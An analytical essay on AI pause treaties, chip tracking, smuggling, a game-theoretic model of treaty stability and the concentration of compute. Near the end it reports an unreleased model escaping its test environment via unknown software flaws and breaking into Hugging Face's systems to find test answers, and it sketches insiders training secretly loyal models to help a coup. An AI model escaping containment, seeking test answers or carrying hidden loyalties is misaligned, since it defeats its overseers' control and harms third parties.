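| Development | Effect on the pause | Barnett's rating |
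|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of existing chips | A rival could train in secret | Difficult to reverse |
| Governments can't track new chip production | The hidden stock would grow | Difficult to reverse |
| Algorithms keep improving | A forbidden AI would need less computing power | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Developers learn to train across many small sites | Each site could stay below the limit on cluster size | Difficult to reverse |
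| Restrictions on research fail | Better methods would keep appearing during the pause | Difficult to reverse |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Nobody could confirm that every copy was gone | Almost impossible to reverse |

He rates only four of the fifteen as reversible: tampering with the equipment that monitors chips, AI companies' political influence, states' refusal to admit inspectors, and weak deterrence. None of these is in the table. The ratings are his own judgement, but the pattern makes sense. A new government can admit inspectors whom the last one kept out, and technicians can replace a monitoring device that someone has learned to fool, but a better algorithm stays known once researchers have found it.

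A dangerous model would remain a problem even if its owner regretted training it, because a government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Developers run many copies of a model during training and save earlier versions. The leading open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In South Africa, inspectors could compare the country's uranium with its production records, but copying a file leaves no shortfall. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

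Governments might not notice when a halt had become impossible. For example, nobody knows how many untracked chips would make a halt impossible. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, since they would lose little if they never used the information.

### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of *f* each year, a hundredfold saving takes log 100 ÷ log *f* years, which is about 1.1 to 4.2 years at those rates. After that time, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴, the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

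| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If training the model took 10²² FLOP, anyone with 16 H100 chips could do it in about a week, and the draft lets people keep that many chips without registering them.

Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled every year, they would have to cut both the training limit and the permitted size of unregistered clusters by two-thirds each year. After three years the 16-chip limit would fall below one, and officials would have to register individual chips. Barnett thinks the approach would probably fail if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

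A pause would slow this progress, but nobody knows by how much. Researchers could not test ideas in the largest training runs, and some of their work would be illegal. If efficiency then improved by only 50% a year, the hundredfold saving would take more than 11 years. How long the pause could last therefore depends heavily on how much the restrictions slow research.

Those restrictions would be hard to verify. Researchers might move to countries that refused to cooperate. A government that kept inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its secret laboratories too. Few people can advance the leading models, though, so a rival might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. But Barnett points out that controls on human researchers would achieve much less if AIs could do the research.

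Training across many small sites is still a limited threat. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Plan A's forecasters estimate that someone using ordinary devices would need 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, which would be impossible to keep secret. This is good evidence that nobody will secretly match the largest companies that way. But decentralised training could still breach an agreement with a low limit, because 0.1 per cent of a 10²⁷ FLOP run is 10²⁴ FLOP.

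### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

The estimate combines evidence about chips that went missing from lawful supply chains with evidence about sellers inside China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, so the plausible range runs from 290,000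 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

The smuggled share is twice the 1.5 per cent of chips that Plan A's planners think inspectors might miss. Their estimate could still be right, because a chip hidden from American customs officers isn't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, which would have to declare it under a deal. The chips smuggled by 2025 will also shrink as a share of the world's stock, to less than 0.4 per cent if that stock grows eightfold by 2029. But smugglers will have moved more by then, and the planners rely partly on sales records, which don't show where a smuggled chip ended up.

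Even a small hidden share of the smuggled chips could be enough to break a low training limit. One per cent of the smuggled total is 6,600 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in under two days if they ran at half their top speed in one well-connected cluster. An agreement modelled on Scher and colleagues' draft therefore needs a much more complete chip inventory than Plan A does. Plan A tolerates some cheating because it assumes the licensed companies will stay far ahead.

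Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American rules generally allowed this, except for certain uses and for customers under sanctions. The United States therefore restricted the sale of the chips more tightly than their use.

Renting chips would be less of a problem during a pause, because inspectors would already be in the data centres. Barnett would even encourage it, since small users who rent don't need their own chips. He also wants new chips to report their location and to stop working if they can't.

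New production is easier to control than chips already sold, because it comes from few factories and new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. IFP, an American think tank, expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce far fewer AI chips than Chinese customers want. It estimates that without American exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from 2026 production as China. A secret Chinese factory could hardly make up that difference within a few years.

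### Models that anyone can download

When a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders get the result of a large training run without needing the chips to do it themselves. Barnett thinks that if a dangerous model were public and small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from using it. If only a limited group had it, the authorities might still stop it from spreading further, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody had made more copies.

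The time governments have to act depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. If the lag were six months, anyone could download a model similar to a dangerous closed one six months after it went on sale. The 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for finding and registering large clusters would use up about two-thirds of that time. It would therefore matter a great deal whether the pause began before or after someone published a model that could do AI research by itself.

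### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two governments would both prefer a pause to a race. Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. It learns more slowly as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy.

In a simplified example, the gap is six units and the follower advances one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. If the leader stops, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up rather than six, because copying adds less as the gap narrows. By the time the gap is three units, copying adds only 0.4 a month. Gan also uses 12 months in the full model, taking the figure from Plan A's forecasters.

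If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more of it. The follower would catch the halted leader in 8.6 months if it began after one year of the pause, and in 5.7 months if it began after two. If the leader can restart at once, this catch-up time is its response window, the time it has to respond to a secret breakout before the breakout becomes decisive.

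Each government weighs compliance against cheating, as outsiders do in the general condition for abstaining. Gan assigns each government a payoff of 2.5 for cooperation, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for a successful secret advance. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the rival resumes development and both governments get the race payoff of 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than cooperation gives.

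Inspectors with less time need more intensive monitoring to keep that 32 per cent chance. If they detect a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of catching it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Each government gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27*m*. Neither will therefore accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 a month. At that rate inspectors need 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

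The follower's catch-up time falls below the critical window in month 18.9. From then on, adequate monitoring costs each government more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing. By month 24, monitoring would cost each government 1.8 and leave it with 0.7, so both would rather race.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
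| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. Halving the cost of monitoring shortens it to 3.45 months. In that case cooperation is still worthwhile in month 31.8, but the example assumes a 36-month pause, so from that month on a cheat could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

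### How much to trust these dates

The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are not based on evidence, and Gan warns that the results are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. In the model, monitoring uses up more than half of what each country gains from cooperation, even at the start. Plan A's supporters expect it to be far cheaper. The summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Neither figure includes the harm from inspectors learning military secrets, which could outweigh the financial cost.

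A 32 per cent chance of detection is also a weak safeguard. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but about two in three attempts would still succeed. By Gan's formula, holding the success rate to 10 per cent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either government would pay for, even at the start of the pause.

Deterrence might also fail if governments thought a race was very likely to end in catastrophe. That fear may lead them to agree to a pause, but a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. When Gan uses Plan A's pessimistic risk figures, which give a race an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. Cooperation is then worthwhile until month 10.4.

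A smaller lead would also be a problem. In a simpler version of the model, where speeds are constant, a follower that gets four-fifths of its progress by copying takes about twice its initial lag to catch up, so a follower three months behind would need about six months. That is less than 6.89 months, so cooperation would not be worthwhile even on the first day.

The main finding is more reliable than the dates. If computing power keeps growing while AI development is paused, each side becomes able to advance faster if it cheats, even though neither appears to have gained on the other. A government that watches only its rival's best models would not notice this change.

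Plan A's pause is due to last about five years, or 60 months. None of Gan's main results comes close. In a version with slower AI progress and a six-year pause, cooperation stopped being worthwhile in month 19.1, and matched safety research delayed this only until month 27.8. On these assumptions, Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or a larger lead.

### Why Plan A's planners expect more time

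The planners expect inspectors to track 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In a scenario on Astral Codex Ten, China uses the rest to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The planners calculate that China would need "somewhere north of a decade" to get a decisive advantage this way. In a discussion of a post by Zvi, someone writing on the planners' behalf said a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

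This estimate differs from Gan's mainly because the two cheats have different goals and their resources grow at different rates. They start with similar resources, since the follower's own research in Gan's model is worth about what 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would produce. But the follower's computing power doubles every six months, whereas a hidden project under Plan A has to rely mostly on the chips it began with, because auditors follow new chips from the factory to licensed data centres.

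Gan's follower also has a much easier task than the hidden project in Plan A. It only has to pass a halted rival that began six months ahead, whereas the hidden project has to build an AI powerful enough to overwhelm a rival. The follower's breakout might not meet that stricter standard, because in the main example the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the highest level of AI first, in month 39.6. The 18.9-month figure therefore matters most if a country could do serious harm with a temporary lead, for example by attacking its rival's computer networks.

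The planners' decade depends on controls that may not work as well as they hope. If auditors lost track of new chips, the hidden project would grow, and its position would be more like that of Gan's follower. Plan A would also publish AI research, so a secret project could use every improvement in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that deals between distrustful governments become impossible once university-scale equipment can train a dangerous AI, and says the work should be finished "before a few decades are up". If a city-sized data centre has a million times the computing power of a university's cluster, and algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the university would be able to do the same work after less than 13 years. A few decades is realistic only if Plan A slows algorithmic progress well below the slowest rate that Barnett cites.

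A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned whether a small chance of winning would deter China from cheating. The scenario treats a secret project as not worth attempting because its chance of victory is below 10 per cent. The reader argued that China would gain from signing and cheating anyway, since the deal would slow the United States. This is a good objection to the claim as stated. If a secret project fails without anyone noticing, China loses little more than the chips, so deterrence has to come from the risk of detection and its consequences.

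Limiting the supply of new chips would address the growth in computing power more directly. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a version of Plan A that does this instead of trying to stop progress in algorithms, and guessed that it would often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Gan's results support the general idea, since cooperation ends sooner when computing power grows faster. But limiting chips would sacrifice much of the economic growth that is supposed to make Plan A attractive.

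The planners worry more about politics than about hidden chips. The reply in the discussion of Zvi's post gave about a 50 per cent chance that the deal would dissolve or become much weaker by 2040, and about a 10 per cent chance that a secret project would succeed. If the deal collapsed openly, both countries could race with all the computing power they had built in the meantime. Kokotajlo thinks this could be 10 or even 100 times as much as they would otherwise have had.

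Plan A relies on each country being able to disable or destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each might hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or both might build them in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Losing the new data centres would return both sides roughly to where they began, which would remove much of the advantage of waiting to cheat. But by the late 2030s those data centres would be doing most of the work in both economies, so each government would have to give its rival the power to shut down much of its own economy.

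## What happens when a few licensed holders control the computing power?

Under a pause, a few companies and governments would run the data centres that everyone else depends on. Inspectors would prefer few holders because fewer sites are easier to watch and guard, but each holder would then have more power over everyone else.

Suppose each licensed company has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing its best model to thieves. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is 18 per cent with one company and 64 per cent with five. But if five companies shared the computing power equally and one tried to dominate the others, the other four would together have four times as much as it did, while a sole licence holder would have no such rivals.

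Even the gain in security is uncertain. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, which studies the arrival of advanced AI, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that a single project would attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, and might still have many staff and buildings to protect. If the extra attention raised the sole company's yearly chance of theft to 5 per cent, its chance of a theft within ten years would be 40 per cent.

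### Who has the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

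Customs records show a similar concentration by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. The remaining 18 per cent is spread across other countries.

The companies that train the leading models often rent their chips. The table combines the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the ownership details in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

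| Developer | Computing power used in December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceX |

These estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the five used roughly a third. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or runs advertising and recommendation systems.

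A government that licensed data centres would mostly be licensing companies that rent computing power to others. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it. A licence holder could cut off a customer that broke the rules, but it could also use its licence to force out a competitor.

Production is even more concentrated. TSMC makes the processors for almost every leading AI chip and joins them to their memory. Only three companies supply that memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took nearly all of it in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and the memory shortage will probably last through 2027. A country that decided now to build its own large data centres would struggle to get the chips, even if it had the money.

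### How licence holders could shape their own rules

A regulator needs evidence about a model to write sensible rules for it, and the company that trained the model has most of that evidence. If the company chooses what to disclose, the regulator will tend to base its rules on precautions the company already takes. Those rules cost existing holders little but may keep newcomers out. The holders can then spend some of the extra profit from reduced competition on lobbying to keep the rules in place.

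Independent evaluators already depend on companies for evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recently questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the risk of losing control of their models. A METR employee writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that every question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so the evaluators couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything from the published report. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the material.

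The companies cooperated, so this isn't evidence of bad faith. But a regulator with no legal right to inspect them would have the same difficulty, and would also have to decide whether to renew their licences.

Compliance costs could also protect the holders from new competitors. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. If following the rules cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's computing budget but could be more than a new company's entire funding.

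Rules for sharing out computing power could have a similar effect. Plan A would use tradable permits to limit the growth of computing power. If governments handed out permits in proportion to what each country already had, the United States would keep about seven times as much computing power as China, and the absolute gap between them would double whenever the total amount of computing power doubled.

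Some likely licence holders are already asking for limits. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Altman may well be sincere, since such limits could slow OpenAI too. But London's patent holders also warned the Crown that letting unknown men print was dangerous, and they profited from the restriction that followed. One test of a proposed limit is whether it would restrain the company's own next model or only the companies trying to catch up.

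### How exclusive access could help someone seize power

People planning a coup have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the government running. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 study of AI-enabled coups that AI could do much of this work instead. A head of government could replace reluctant officials and soldiers with AIs that obeyed only him. Someone inside an AI company could make a model secretly loyal to them, so that it behaved normally until it had a chance to help. Anyone with exclusive access to the best models could also use them to plan strategy, attack computer networks or design weapons before others had comparable defences.

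Suppose a company's models are a year ahead of everyone else's. Its chief executive gets a few engineers to train a secret loyalty into the model that writes most of the company's code. That model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on. The army buys the new models to operate drones and manage supplies. If the executive then tries to take power, the government's own weapons may no longer obey it.

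Nobody has attempted this plot, and it could fail. An engineer might talk, auditors might find the loyalty, or the army might keep enough human soldiers to resist. If the company rented its chips, their owner could switch them off.

An American president would have less to fear from the owners of the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the government might take control of AI development under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct supplies for national defence. Without nationalising any private companies, the president might claim so much computing power for a government project that they could no longer train leading models. Whether the law allows this is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

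Licensing would make some of these plots easier by removing competitors with the skill and the motive to expose them. A single project would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies would, which Forethought expects to make a coup more likely. Inspectors could help, but only if they examined a model's training data and tested its behaviour as well as checking how much computing power was used, because a model trained well below a FLOP limit can still have a secret loyalty.

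### Why excluded states might build their own

Under the main plans for a pause, Washington and Beijing would make most of the decisions. Other countries would come to depend on licensed companies for the AI in their hospitals, tax offices and armies. Those companies, or their governments, could raise the price or threaten to cut off the service. Countries that had no say in the rules would have good reason to build their own data centres. Inspectors would then have more to watch, and the original holders would be less willing to hold back.

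China has already responded to restrictions in this way. Epoch AI reports that after Nvidia's official exports paused in 2025, Huawei became the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. The restrictions gave Huawei a protected market at home but left China far behind. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and without foreign memory that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028.

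Europe is also starting from a low base. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* forecasts that the continent will have about 2 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, roughly what OpenAI alone was using a year earlier. The forecast for 2031 is almost 21 gigawatts if companies and governments complete most of the projects they have announced. American companies often build data centres abroad and will probably own some of this capacity, so the figure overstates how independent Europe would be.

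Some countries might react more aggressively. If the United States merged its AI projects, China might merge its own, try harder to steal American models, or even blockade Taiwan, where TSMC is based. But a blockade would hurt China too. According to Epoch AI, China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply as the United States.

Most states accepted unequal rules on nuclear weapons partly because their neighbours gave up the same weapons. That reason would be weaker for AI, because a country without good AI would lose income as well as military strength.

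### Models that never leave the company

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to control. Staff were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Another option was to offer narrower products with limited outside access. Neither company had announced a plan, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

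When a company keeps a model internal, criminals and hostile governments can't simply buy access to it, and the company can still publish useful results, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased model. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models.

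An accident at OpenAI, in which an unreleased model harmed another company, supports the spokesperson's point. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* recounts that, during a test, the model used previously unknown software flaws to escape its closed test environment. It then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

A company that keeps its best model to itself creates an enclave without a public licence. Outsiders go without the technology, as they would under a ban, but no government has chosen the holder or set conditions. The company decides what to use the model for, who may inspect it, and how long to keep it private.

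Outsiders may not know how far behind they are. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months. That comparison can't include models companies have kept secret, so the real gap is probably larger.

Legislation could encourage this secrecy by accident. A company could avoid the MONITOR Act's approval process by never releasing its model. The draft SAFE AI Act would close this gap because its tests also cover internal use.

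Governments could also limit how much computing power companies use for internal work. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80 per cent to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and development. At the end of 2025, that rule would have cut OpenAI's research share from about 870,000 H100 equivalents to 350,000. It would also have slowed safety research, unless regulators counted safety research separately.

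For now, outsiders have to rely on the companies' own promises. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security. Several employees still feared that executives would put profits before safety.

### One guarded project or models for everyone?

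People who want to concentrate AI development fear that a single dangerous model, built anywhere, could cause a catastrophe. If ten companies are at the frontier, everyone's safety depends on the most careless one. A sole project could stop after a worrying test result without losing to another company in the same country, and it could use the government's best security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

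A sole project could also have internal checks. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether governments should create one, suggests that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse new training runs. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause and dispute decisions anonymously through a protected channel. Separate teams would measure and manage the risks. Forethought asks what would stop such a project from ignoring these checks once it became extremely powerful. Congress could still cut off its money, but that might not stop the project if its AIs were already running the army.

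People who want to spread AI widely fear domination more than accidents. Open-weight models offer some protection, because a foreign company can't take back a model that a government has already downloaded. Independent researchers can search the model for hidden loyalties, and local companies can adapt it without asking permission. If many countries have similar AI, an aggressor will face defenders with much the same abilities.

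However, nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. Kokotajlo thinks societies could manage most misuse by small groups, but makes an exception for biological weapons, because attackers may have the advantage. Open-weight models don't give anyone more chips. A country with 10,000 chips can run the same model as a company with a million, but only a hundredth as many copies. Publishing model weights therefore protects outsiders from losing access, but does much less to stop a company or government with far more computing power from dominating them.

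Hadshar and Davidson tentatively favour several Western AI projects over one, though they consider the choice very uncertain. They expect regulation to limit reckless competition and companies to compete to appear safer. Their case is strongest on access to AI, because companies with rivals have to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly can break a promise to share its AI. Their case is weaker on regulation, since Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would restrain the leading companies.

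Governments might be able to limit only the most dangerous AI abilities. Another proposal from Forethought would have an international project do this, restricting AI research especially, while encouraging helpful abilities such as forecasting. This would give outsiders more of the benefits and less reason to race. The proposal's author isn't sure it is technically possible, and the same programming skill can be used for both medical software and AI research.

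### What could keep the holders in check

Licensed companies could audit one another, since competitors know what to look for and have a commercial reason to report each other's violations. But having several license holders means more sites to guard, and auditors may pass a rival's secrets to their own company. Companies also have little reason to report a bad practice they all share or a rule that keeps newcomers out, so some auditors would have to come from outside the industry.

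Plan A goes further by making research public. Outsiders could see the training code, model designs and experimental results, and could run any experiment that a company's researchers could. Model weights and customer data would stay secret. Planned Obsolescence explains that evaluators would no longer have to guess in advance which facts might matter, and that anyone could check whether a company was following the rules. A secret loyalty would also be much harder to hide.

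In return, companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, the United States would give up much of its lead, and a hidden project could use every published method. The METR employee expects governments will probably settle for outside auditors, some working inside the companies. That would protect more secrets but leave the public more dependent on the auditors' judgement.

Sharing the benefits could give outsiders a reason to accept the arrangement. Plan A would let companies in other countries catch up and would pay citizens a dividend as AI replaced their jobs. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends giving countries outside a multinational project major benefits and credible assurances that the project's members won't later violate their sovereignty.

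Such assurances are hard to make credible, because a holder with vastly superior AI could stop paying. Outsiders would be safer with data centres on their own territory, because a foreign company can't take those away as easily as it can stop payments. But each new site gives someone another place to steal a model, or a government another place to attempt a breakout. The leading companies would also have to slow down long enough for others to catch up.

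Building new data centres within a rival's reach, as Plan A suggests, would also weaken a government that tried to use its AI against that rival. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. But construction would probably be slower so far from home, and the host or the nearby rival might steal the models. A false alarm could also lead the rival to destroy data centres that millions of people depended on. The arrangement might protect China from an American president, but it would do little to protect Americans if he used AI against them.

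Licences could also expire. *AGI and World Government* recommends governing the first AGI project under an explicitly temporary agreement, with permanent rules to follow. As with the exemptions for methyl bromide, a holder would lose its permission unless others agreed to renew it. Companies might be less willing to build expensive data centres under short licences, and some might rush risky work to finish before the deadline. A five-year licence would also offer little protection if, after three years, the holder had become too powerful for governments to enforce the expiry date.
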